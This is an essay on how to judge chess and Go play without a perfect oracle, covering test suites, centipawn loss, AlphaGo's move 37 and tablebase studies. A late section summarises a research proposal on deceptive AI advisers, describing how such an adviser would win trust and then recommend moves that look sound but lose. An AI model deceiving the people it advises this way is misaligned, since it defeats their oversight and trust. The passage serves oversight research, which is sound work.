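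The argument holds whatever the true percentage is, but 99% looks optimistic for a player who knows only the game values. Gévay and Danner's program had every value in Nine Men's Morris but won less than a quarter of its games against masters on a website. People can go wrong in many more ways in chess, but a player who picks arbitrarily among drawing moves will also miss many chances to provoke mistakes.

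The morris results also suggest that some of the gain is available without studying people, since the rankings came from the game alone. But Jansen, a member of the team behind the chess computer Deep Thought, argues in the doctoral thesis *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992) that any strategy for beating the game value contains at least an implicit model of the opponent, because nobody can beat that value unless the opponent makes a mistake. Ranking draws by the share of won positions nearby makes sense if the opponent makes mistakes more or less at random, which is a crude model that could be improved.

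The model doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose an opponent errs after 20% of a player's correct moves, and the player can predict whether the opponent will err but is wrong 30% of the time. When the player predicts an error, the chance of one is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.3}\approx37\%$$

and when the player predicts a correct reply, it is about 10%. Choosing the move after which an error seems likely is therefore much better than choosing at random, and it costs nothing because both moves are correct. Jansen's general rule is that predictions help to break ties whenever they are right more than half the time. Under the standard of correctness, ties are everywhere.

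Deliberate mistakes are riskier. Jansen analysed a simplified game in which each player always has one best move and one worse one. If the opponent errs half the time and the player's predictions of the opponent's moves are wrong with probability $e$, a deliberate mistake helps only if the opponent's errors lose more than $1/(1-2e)$ times as much as the mistake does. If the predictions are wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 2.5 times. He concluded that deliberate mistakes work best against opponents of moderate strength, because weak players err anyway and the strongest seldom do.

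### Whether distance to the end ranks the moves

One could object that game values are coarse only because they leave out time, and that the distances in a tablebase can rank moves with the same value. The best move in a won position would then be the one that wins fastest, and the best move in a lost position would be the one that delays the loss longest.

This doesn't help with drawn positions, where there is no forced win to measure the distance to. Gévay and Danner note that it isn't clear which player should want a draw to take longer. They defined a distance for draws, but it counts how long the game stays in groups of positions that are better or worse for a player than the final group, so they had to rank the groups first.

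In won positions, distance ranks the moves, but the ranking matters little to a perfect player, who wins with any of them unless the fifty-move rule allows a draw first. A fallible player may do better with a slower win. If one move forces checkmate in nine through hard-to-find moves and another leads to a simple ending won in thirty, most people should choose the simple ending. Different measures of distance can also give different winning moves as the fastest.

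The reply is most convincing for lost positions. Holding out longer gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake, and in chess it may bring a draw under the fifty-move rule. Jansen tested the idea on the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen usually wins. Masters find this ending harder than its reputation suggests. In the 24 master games Jansen analysed, they chose a move that delayed the win about once every three moves.

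In his first series of experiments, four people and a chess computer played the queen against two programs that defended with the help of a table. One program always made a move that held out as long as possible. The other could give up as many as four moves of resistance if it predicted that its opponent would then waste more. It based its predictions on habits such as people's preference for giving check. The players wasted an average of 0.99 moves per turn against the first program and 1.36 against the second. But the second program gave up about 0.42 moves per turn, so the players' net loss was 0.94, slightly less than against the first. A revised program produced much the same result. With so few players, this is modest evidence that the longest defence is not always the hardest to play against, and it does not show that a defender should ignore distance.

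Programmers have since built much better models of human opponents. The developers of the free engine Leela Chess Zero have tuned versions of it to play people after starting without a piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which such a version started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player or minor master. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed. Almost all chess players believe that starting without a rook loses against correct play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every move the engine made was correct until its opponent gave the win away, and correctness cannot explain how the engine got its opponents to make those mistakes.

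The engine's results also depended on how well its model fitted the opponent. Its developers had tuned it for people strong enough to score 50% against it, so it often accepted an early draw by repetition when the opening went well for the human. Weaker players took these draws, but stronger ones played on and often lost. The match is better evidence than the much larger number of games people have played against these versions online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, which would inflate the engine's online record.

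In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman and Whittington, 2025), two engine programmers disagreed about whether a lost position has a strongest move. Larry Kaufman, who is also a grandmaster, said it doesn't, unless "strongest" means delaying checkmate for as long as possible. He said people use the word to mean the move with the best practical chance of saving the game. Chris Whittington objected that an engine with an evaluation does find a strongest move. Kaufman answered that the strongest move would then be a matter of opinion, since it would depend on the engine's evaluation. Whittington replied that any evaluation can rank the moves, so one always ranks first. He is right that a ranking always exists, but a tester would still need a reason to prefer one ranking to another, and the game values don't provide one because every move loses.

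### What an expert means by a strong move

Chess players have long judged moves by their practical chances. Jansen remarks that people often call a position "better" because the opponent has more ways to go wrong in it. *Objectively worse but practically better* (Price, 2021) describes an example from the second game of the 2021 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. At one point the engine evaluated the position as exactly even, but the commentators, grandmasters Judit Polgar and Anish Giri, thought White had a significant advantage in practice. Giri explained that Black's pawns and queen formed a pattern nobody had seen before, so Nepomniachtchi could not rely on experience to find his moves.

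Carlsen had reached this position by choosing a line the engine rated as slightly worse for him. Giri suggested that this might take Nepomniachtchi out of his preparation, because players seldom study lines where the opponent deliberately gives up an advantage. One of Price's readers suggested instead that the engine might have rated the move more highly if it had analysed for longer. Nepomniachtchi held the draw, and according to another reader, Carlsen later made a big mistake and had to scramble for the draw himself.

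Price treats the engine's evaluation as the objective truth for practical purposes, but it is an estimate, and nobody knows the position's game value. Even if the position was a draw, Polgar and Giri could have been right that White was better in practice. Similarly, an expert who prefers one of two moves that a tablebase lists as draws isn't contradicting the table, and a tester who counts that preference as an error will underrate the expert.

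If the table lists a move as losing, an expert who says it holds the draw is wrong. But if the expert says only that the move is the best try against a tired opponent with five minutes left, the table can't show whether the expert is right, even if the move is a mistake. A tester would have to find out how such opponents reply.

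## Expert judgement as the standard

To reuse an expert's judgement, a tester has to write it down. The usual method is to collect positions, record the move that experts consider best in each, and count how often a program chooses it. Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published such a test, with 24 positions, in 1982, and it was a standard in computer chess for about twenty years. Under the rules given by Kopec Chess Services, a person or program has two minutes for each position and may name up to four moves in order of preference. The experts' move earns one point if it is named first, half a point if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth. Bratko and Kopec believed that all but two of the positions had a single best move.

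Half of the positions test tactics, which are mostly short forced sequences that win material or give checkmate. The other half test pawn levers, which are pawn moves that challenge the opponent's pawns and change the pawn structure. The benefit of a lever often comes too late for a search to reach, so a program needs some knowledge of pawns to find the move.

### What a score means

In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec reproduce a table that converts scores into ratings. A score from 9 to 12 means a rating between 2000 and 2199, 13 to 16 means 2200 to 2399, and 17 or more means at least 2400. They tested six commercial programs, four of which also had ratings on a Swedish list based on hundreds of games each. The test overrated all four by 170 to 260 points. It put them in the same order as the Swedish list, except that two tied. They took this as strong support for the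 test, although a random ordering of four programs would match the list that well about one time in twelve.

Older results fit the table less well. Marsland's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* lists scores from 1981, when the program BCP scored 13, a master's score according to the table, but had a rating of 1685. A chess computer with a higher estimated rating, 1885, scored less than 7. In 1989 Cray Blitz found 20 of the 24 moves and Deep Thought found 17, though Deep Thought won that year's world computer championship.

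With only 24 positions, a program can gain or lose several points by luck. Its programmer can also adjust it until it solves them, which may make it play worse in other positions. Marsland accepted this objection in principle, but thought the test had still done some good, because programmers learned from the lever positions how much pawn structure matters. If most programs solve a position and one doesn't, that program probably has an error.

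Larger collections reduce the effect of luck. Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, assembled 5,551 positions by scanning diagrams from about 25 sources, mostly chess books. They described themselves as poor chess players and relied on the books for the answers. For openings, they used the annotated games of the world champions Alekhine and Karpov. They picked positions where the champion, analysing the game afterwards, seemed to think only one move was best, and where the player had usually chosen a different one. They took the player's choice as evidence that the best move was hard to find.

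Other researchers skipped the annotations and treated every move a grandmaster had played as the right answer. This turns every position in the games into a test question. But Lang and Smith pointed out that many positions have more than one correct move, and that such a test can't measure any player stronger than the grandmasters. A program loses a point when it avoids a mistake that the grandmaster made.

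Even a test with carefully chosen answers may not work for a player much stronger than those its designers had in mind. Jens Nielsen designed a test to predict the ratings of chess computers, and his predictions for 46 computers had a standard deviation of about 80 points. His prediction for Deep Thought was 379 points too low.

### Wrong answers and second solutions

An agreed move is a sound test oracle only if it is correct, and a complete one only if no other move is correct. Chess problemists call an unintended solution a cook, and Lang and Smith used the word for any alternative with the same game value as the expected answer. Years of computer testing had turned up 24 cooks and one wrong answer in *Win at Chess*, Fred Reinfeld's collection of 300 positions. Most of the cooks were trivial. If one move wins a knight and another gives checkmate, both win the game, but nobody would object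 to a test that expects the checkmate. The Bratko-Kopec test had one known cook.

To allow for cooks, Lang and Smith listed several acceptable moves for some positions. For others, they listed a tempting mistake and gave a point for any other move. The second format doesn't require anyone to know the best move, but it gives a point for every other mistake.

They guessed that 2 to 3% of their questions (roughly 110 to 170 positions) were defective because of wrong analysis, misprints or typing errors, not counting trivial cooks. They thought this hardly mattered as long as no program scored 80%, since nearly all the lost points would come from the program's own errors. But a perfect player would lose points on most of the defective questions and score about 97 or 98%. A program that made the same mistakes as the experts could score 100%, so near the top of the scale a higher score may come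 from worse play.

Nobody knows whether the experts were right about some of the hardest questions. In position 2 of the Bratko-Kopec test, the expected answer is a pawn sacrifice, and none of the 21 programs that Marsland listed in 1989 found it. In an online discussion with another programmer, brucemo (1996), Robert Hyatt reported that his program Crafty evaluated the sacrifice at −0.1 for White and its own choice at +0.1. The difference is only a fifth of a pawn, so Crafty could easily have been wrong about which move was better. Both moves may also keep the game value, in which case the test marks a correct move as an error.

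### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. Move 37 of the second game is the best-known example of a program's move that experts misjudged. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals normally play shoulder hits lower, because one on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which they considered too generous.

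One of the commentators checked his screens in case someone had made a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, was also startled but soon found the move beautiful. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from the middle of the game, while the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played "a near perfect game", according to the Future of Life Institute.

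The move's reputation kept rising. DeepMind later described it as the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. In the analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a newer engine, would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move.

This evidence shows that the first reactions were unreliable, but it doesn't prove that move 37 was correct. AlphaGo could have made a small mistake there and won anyway. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that another professional, Yoo Changhyuk, thought Lee lost because of errors he made much later, when he was short of time. KataGo's agreement is better evidence, because KataGo evaluated the position and not the result of the game. But it learned in a similar way to AlphaGo, so it may share some of AlphaGo's errors.

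Experts can also be right when they think a program has blundered. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played. Commentators called AlphaGo's reply a mistake, and AlphaGo lost. In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, it made another move that looked like a mistake to them, but Google suggested that it might have been a creative and effective new idea. The commentators' first impressions of the two moves were much the same, so a tester with only those impressions could not have told the blunder from the good move.

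A comment in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* argues that people fitted their ideas of intuition and creativity to AlphaGo after it won. People fitted their ideas about good play to the program in a similar way. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, where, according to a Go saying, there is only defeat. They also describe an early corner invasion that textbooks had long described as unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, and at least one professional soon tried the new version in an official game.

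The professionals had good reason to change their minds, because a program that beats them probably chooses some moves better than they do. But their later opinions are less useful as an independent check on the program, since they depend partly on its results and, in some cases, on its evaluations. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang wrote detailed commentaries on the match, which include AlphaGo's assessments during the games.

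### Average centipawn loss

Once engines became stronger than people, testers could use an engine's evaluations instead of a master's judgement. An engine doesn't tire, and it applies the same rules to every position. Engines usually report evaluations in centipawns. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains that a centipawn is a hundredth of the basic value of a pawn.

The centipawn loss of a move is the difference between the engine's evaluation of its own best move and its evaluation of the move the player chose. Averaged over $N$ moves, this gives

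$$\text{average centipawn loss}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(E(b_i)-E(m_i)\bigr)$$

where $b_i$ is the engine's best move, $m_i$ is the player's move and $E$ is the engine's evaluation from the player's point of view. If a player makes three moves that cost nothing and one that costs 100 centipawns, the average is 25. Another player who loses 25 centipawns on each of four moves has the same average, though the first may have thrown away a draw and the second may have made no mistake at all.

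Guid and Bratko used this measure in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* to compare fourteen world champions, many of whom never played each other. They had Crafty analyse 1,397 games from world championship matches, starting at move 12 to leave out most of the opening theory players memorised. Crafty searched 12 plies (six moves by each side), and 13 in endgames. The analysis covered over 37,000 positions and took 36 computers more than ten days.

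They ignored a move if Crafty judged that both it and Crafty's own choice left the player more than two pawns ahead, or that both left the player more than two pawns behind. Otherwise they would have penalized players for sensibly choosing a safe move when winning easily or a risky one when losing.

| Champion | Average loss in centipawns |
|---|---|
| Capablanca | 10.1 |
| Kramnik | 10.6 |
| Karpov | 12.8 |
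| Kasparov | 12.9 |
| Fischer | 13.8 |
| Tal | 14.9 |
| Euwe | 17.8 |
| Steinitz | 23.0 |

Capablanca liked quiet positions, where it is easier to avoid errors, so Guid and Bratko also estimated how hard each position was. They had Crafty search one ply deeper at a time. Whenever the program's top move changed, they added the gap between its best and second-best evaluations to the position's complexity score. The champions made bigger errors in positions with higher complexity scores. When Guid and Bratko adjusted the results as if every champion had faced positions of average complexity, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

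### A judge weaker than the champions

Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than several of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the ranking therefore showed who played most like Crafty. He pointed out that the method would rank Crafty itself first. He also expected it to rank engines stronger than Crafty roughly in reverse order of strength, since a stronger engine would tend to choose different moves from Crafty more often.

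Riis pointed to a crushing bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short. At the depth used in the study, Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its top twenty moves. Crafty also scored Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as a 0.41-pawn error, although according to Riis it was the only clear way to win. Riis found no such drastic misjudgements of Capablanca, whose simpler play suited the program.

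Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, had already argued that small errors by the program would cancel out over so many positions. They now added a calculation, which appeared alongside Riis's review. Suppose each position has one best move and $n$ inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability $p$, and the program finds it with probability $c$. Each picks at random among the inferior moves when wrong, independently of the other. They then agree with probability

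$$p'=pc+\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{n}$$

If a program is right 70% of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with the program in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions, respectively. These agreement rates are lower than the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as strong as the program gets no special advantage.

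The formula gives the correct order whenever $c$ is greater than $1/(n+1)$, so with ten inferior moves, even a program that was right only 10% of the time could rank the champions if it had enough positions. That is hard to believe of any real program. It follows from the assumption that the program's errors are independent of the player's, in which case a large sample averages them out. Riis objects that the errors are related. In this example, a copy of the program would agree with it 100% of the time despite being wrong in three positions out of ten, while a perfect player would agree with it only 70% of the time.

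This matters for the champions to the extent that their choices resembled Crafty's for reasons other than quality. The best evidence comes from repeating the study with other programs. In Guid and Bratko, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, the stronger engine Rybka 3 gave much the same ranking, with Capablanca and Kramnik still first and second and Euwe and Steinitz still at the bottom. But Karpov and Kasparov changed places, and Fischer did significantly better. So the broad ranking isn't peculiar to Crafty, but the order of players with similar scores depends on the engine. Such comparisons can't reveal a bias that the engines share. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes, for example, that a quiet player is likely to lose fewer centipawns than one who improves their chances of winning by seeking out complications.

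The scores mean little without the engine and settings that produced them. One reader calculated that if Kasparov lost an average of about an eighth of a pawn per move, Crafty should expect to win a pawn from him every eight moves, which is absurd. Guid and Bratko replied that the scores measure only the distance from the program's choices. They also showed that Rybka's average scores differed considerably from Crafty's for the same games. Ten versions of various engines, all searching 12 plies, gave one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca scores ranging from −0.35 to +0.20.

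Later studies used stronger engines and more games. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that Jean-Marc Alliot used such an engine to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games, then predicted the results of imaginary matches from the analysis. He predicted, for instance, that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43.

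Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 Go moves by 1,242 professionals with an engine's choices, measuring how much each move changed the engine's estimate of the chance of winning. They found that the professionals' moves improved significantly after strong Go engines became available. The engine was a much better player than the professionals, so this probably reflects real improvement. But the professionals had been studying with engines, and the measure would also count it as improvement if some of them had merely copied engine habits that make no difference to the result.

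### Networks that learn from the judge

The players in these studies mostly formed their styles without the engine that judged them. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took both the lessons and the exam from the same engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they collected positions from ten million online games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations. They converted its centipawns $c$ into an estimated chance of winning:

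$$\text{win percentage}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An even position gives 50%, and an extra pawn raises this to 59%. If a player is already nine pawns ahead, another pawn adds only about one percentage point.

They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these percentages from the position and the move. To play, a network predicts a percentage for each legal move and picks the move with the highest. It is called searchless because it doesn't examine continuations. The largest network has 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site.

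Ruoss and his colleagues counted how often a network picked Stockfish's top move in new games, and compared its ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's. They also set 10,000 puzzles, which a network solved only if it found every move of the published solution, and held a tournament between the programs. About 15% of the positions from the new games, mostly early ones, were also in the training data, compared with 1.3% of the puzzle positions.

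| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest searchless network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the reference) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

AlphaZero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, solved almost the same share of puzzles as the network that plays without searching ahead, but its rating was 171 points higher. Players know that a puzzle has a solution worth finding, while most positions in a game have no such clear solution.

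Two players in the table have higher ratings than the reference. If a tester graded all of them by how often they chose the reference's top move, neither could beat the reference, which matches its own choices by definition. Leela would lose a point whenever it chose a different move, even a better one. So would Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position, though it is the same program as the reference using its time differently. Average centipawn loss has the same limit, because the reference's own loss is zero and no player's can be lower. Agreement can show that a club player or a new network comes close to the reference, which is useful to know, but it can't show that any player is better.

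Counting top moves also penalises some differences that don't matter. When Stockfish gave several moves the same score, Ruoss and his colleagues picked one arbitrarily as the best. They gave every forced checkmate a win percentage of 100, so a network could choose a checkmate in two and get no credit because the recorded answer was a checkmate in nine.

They also gave some of the same tests to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that had learned chess only from text. It received the moves of the game so far in ordinary chess notation. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier experimenter had found that it struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move. A tester can be sure that a move is illegal, but has to trust the published solution when judging a legal move that differs from it.

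A reference engine can also be badly wrong about a particular position. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave two engines a composed position known as Plaskett's puzzle. At a tournament in 1987, Mikhail Tal was the only grandmaster to solve it. After 77 seconds, at a search depth of 30, Stockfish 14 evaluated the position as 2.84 pawns in Black's favour, and the winning knight move wasn't among its five highest-rated moves. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it had found the move and evaluated the position as 3.99 pawns in White's favour.

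A tester who used the shallower search as the standard would have counted Tal's solution as an error of at least 156 centipawns. Stockfish was slow to find the solution because it uses shortcuts for moves that look poor, and the solution gives up a piece when already behind. Leela did worse on a corrected version of the puzzle. It examined 60 million positions without finding the forced checkmate, and spent over 92% of the search on a different first move. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the correct first move for it, Leela found the rest after examining 5.5 million positions.

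### Advisers who may be lying

If no reference is stronger than the player being judged, a weaker judge might still learn something by questioning that player. James Miller and three co-authors proposed a way to study this in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. In their proposal, a chess player receives advice from a much stronger program. A random draw at the start of the game decides whether the program's advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which was drawn.

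Their design uses four programs: the player, an honest adviser, a deceptive adviser and an opponent. The first three learn by playing many games together, the way AlphaZero learned chess. The opponent learns separately so that it doesn't adapt to the advice, and the experimenters adjust its computing power until it plays as well as the player does without an adviser. Before each turn, the adviser may suggest one or more moves, with or without reasons. The player commits to a move before hearing the advice and can then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so the experimenters can see when advice changes a decision. People could later take the player's place.

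The main result would be the probability of honesty below which the player does best to ignore all advice. A player with a threshold of 20% would be better at using untrustworthy advice than one with a threshold of 40%.

Following advice blindly is sometimes better than ignoring it, and the experiment has to avoid those cases. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. Guessing wins 10% of the time, so following the advice is better whenever the adviser is more than 10% likely to be honest. A chess player with almost no chance of saving the game is in a similar position. Now suppose that the game is even, the players are equal, and following an honest adviser always wins while following a deceptive one always loses. If the adviser is 40% likely to be honest, following the advice blindly scores 40% and ignoring it scores 50%, so the player can gain from the advice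 only by telling good suggestions from bad ones.

A deceptive adviser has to recommend moves that look good to the player but fail later, because a player who noticed blunders would stop listening. It may need to give good advice first to win trust, but if that advice is too good, the player may reach a position they can win without help. Miller and his co-authors think such an adviser would need a model of how people judge moves. They point to a modified version of AlphaZero that has had some success in predicting when people will make serious mistakes.

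Honest advisers also face a difficulty, because a correct move can look very strange. A professional in 2016 would have been suspicious of an adviser that recommended move 37, and a deceptive adviser could have given the same assurances as an honest one. A player who follows only the suggestions they can understand is safer, but gives up the moves for which they most need an adviser.

Another version of the proposal gives the player both advisers at once and lets them debate, which could save the player a lot of work. Suppose the first adviser recommends a move and the second says that it allows checkmate in five. The first adviser then picks the defence it considers best and the second shows how to break through it, so the player has to follow only one line instead of about 810,000. The first adviser has a strong incentive to pick the toughest defence available.

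The method is less convincing when the advisers disagree about which side is better in a complicated position where neither side has a quick checkmate. The player could ask them to play on from that position, each taking the side it claims is better. But an imperfect adviser could be right about the position and still lose by making a mistake thirty moves later.

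## Experts and engines measured against computed truth

When few enough pieces are left on the board, people can look up the correct play in a table instead of trusting an adviser or an expert. Since the 1970s they have used such tables to check what masters taught and how well they played, and more recently to count engines' mistakes. Most of these comparisons count a slow win as correct.

### Two endings that masters misjudged

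In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a player with a king and knight against a king and two bishops. The defender puts the knight on the square diagonally next to a corner, keeps the king beside it and waits. For more than a century, textbooks taught that this defence draws. In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the ending and found that the bishops win, both against this set-up and in general, though winning the knight can take up to 66 moves.

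The fifty-move rule turns some of the longest wins back into draws, and for some years FIDE allowed extra moves in this ending. The textbooks were still wrong, because they based their verdict on the claim that the bishops could make no progress, not on this rule. The experts probably agreed because most of them had taken the verdict from the same analysis, in which case their agreement added little evidence.

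Masters knew that a queen should beat a rook, but they overestimated their ability to win the ending. Thompson had computed a table of about four million positions for it, which was used at a conference in Toronto in 1977 to defend the rook's side perfectly. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried repeatedly to win with the queen and failed. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes a report of the event by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who wrote that masters could ordinarily count on winning this ending against any human opponent.

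Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, took up the same challenge soon afterwards. He had fifty moves to win the rook from a position where perfect play wins it in 31. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win it in time. He studied the ending, tried again from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

In the first game Browne had 19 moves to spare. If he never let the rook's side reach a drawn arrangement of the pieces, only one of his moves was a mistake, the one that used up the last spare move. His earlier slow moves had used up most of the 19, but each still left him with a won game.

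John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, wrote several books in which he tried to explain the tables' moves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* cites his 2002 study for the claim that optimal play can look "outright weird" to people. *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, also says that correct endgame play is sometimes highly artificial and counter-intuitive.

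An expert who rejects a strange move may still be right about the game value. Some strange moves are the only ones that keep the result, and an expert who rejects one of those has misjudged the position. Others only win a few moves sooner than the natural move, which also wins. A table that lists the fastest win doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a tester has to look up the natural move as well.

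### Michie's human window

After their defeat, Berliner and Day wanted to know the key ideas behind the program's defence. Thompson could not explain them, and his program did not contain them, because its table listed the right move for every position but no general rules such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board". Michie concluded that people should judge a program by whether they can follow its method, as well as by its results.

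A programmer can trade memory for calculation. At one extreme, the program stores an answer for every position and calculates nothing. A table published in 1977 for the ending of king and pawn against king had 98,304 entries. At the other extreme, the program stores only the rules and searches every line to the end of the game.

People could use the first program's table if it were printed like a telephone directory, but the entries wouldn't give reasons. The second program just tries everything, which is easy to understand, but people would lose track after a few moves if they tried to do the same. Michie called the first method human-executable and the second human-intelligible.

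Some methods combine qualities of both extremes. One uses rules that group positions by features a player would recognise and give a move for each group. Another splits the ending into a series of smaller goals, each near enough to reach with a short search. The human window is the range of methods that a person can both understand and carry out. It includes the instructions for king and rook against king that Marić and his colleagues verified, but not Thompson's table. Michie thought researchers had to find out case by case whether a task has a human window at all.

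He cared about this because people have to supervise machines. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept the human operators on to override it if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when it was working properly, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have. Similarly, a master watching an engine play a full game of chess may understand each move on its own and still be unable to tell a deep idea from a malfunction.

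### How often people blunder

Browne, Berliner and Day are only three players. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a much larger sample in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took every position with at most six pieces from two collections of games and checked each player's move against a tablebase. One collection contained mostly very fast games between amateurs on an internet server, and the other contained games between top players at international tournaments. After leaving out lost positions, in which no move can be a mistake, they had 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 by masters.

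They measured how dangerous a position is by the share of its legal moves that are mistakes. If $b$ of $n$ legal moves are mistakes, the share is $\beta=b/n$, which is also the chance that a player who moves at random goes wrong. Now suppose that a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given correct move as any given mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

$$\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b}=\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

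This simple model fits the data fairly well with $c$ at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the masters. It gives these error rates:

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Masters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

The position affected error rates more than the player's rating did. Among the amateurs, raising the share of available moves that were mistakes by 20 percentage points increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. Players rated 2700 erred more often when 90% of the available moves were mistakes than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

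Anderson and colleagues could also compare players on exactly the same position, because some endings had come up thousands of times. In most of their examples, stronger players made fewer mistakes. In a few, rating made no difference, and in a few others the stronger players did worse. The positions where they did worse were all won positions in which the player risked nothing worse than a draw, so the strong players can't have been giving up the win as part of some deeper plan. They had presumably learned a habit that usually works but fails in these positions.

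An error rate therefore depends on the positions as much as on the player. Reporting that a player makes mistakes on 2% of moves means little without specifying the positions.

### Champion programs and their mistakes

Awari is an African game in which two players sow 48 seeds around a board of twelve pits and try to capture more than half. John Romein and Henri Bal solved it in 2002, then used their database to check the moves that two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. People had assumed that both were almost perfect.

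The games came from a single tournament, so the exact percentages may be partly due to chance. But chance can't explain a gap as large as the one between 87% and "almost perfect". Until 2002 people could compare these programs only with weaker players, so a program that beat everyone looked perfect.

Chess engines do far better in the simplest endings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every legal position of nine endings with three or four pieces, treating mirror images as one and leaving out positions where all moves lead to the same result. They used two versions of its neural network, an early one with a rating of 1717 and a fully trained one with a rating of 3062. Each played once on instinct, choosing the move that the network rated most promising, and once with a search of 400 simulations, each of which normally adds one position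 to the search. The four-piece endings alone had 20.6 million positions, with these error rates:

| | Early network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10% | 0.23% |
| With 400 simulations | 0.83% | 0.0035% |

The trained network with search made 714 mistakes in all. When Haque and colleagues raised the limit to 1,600 simulations, it made 89. In positions with three pieces, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play.

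Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but sometimes it replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position each side has a king and a pawn, and White can win only by pushing the pawn two squares. The network preferred this move by a small margin. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela switched to a king move that only draws. Both pawns promote before White wins the new black queen with a series of checks, so every position along the winning line looked like a draw until the search got that far. Leela settled on the right move after about 2,700 simulations.

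In a master's thesis on the same experiments, Haque (2021) added a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table for this ending is much larger, so she tested a random 1% of it, which left 830,716 positions after she removed those without a real choice. With 400 simulations, Leela chose a wrong move in 0.086% of these positions, about 25 times as often as in the four-piece endings. In one position it chose the right move for the first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until it had run about 80,000.

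Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two leading free engines playing without search, with both set to a rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. If Stockfish's rating was set with its built-in handicap, which makes it choose weaker moves on purpose, Stockfish's normal error rate is lower.

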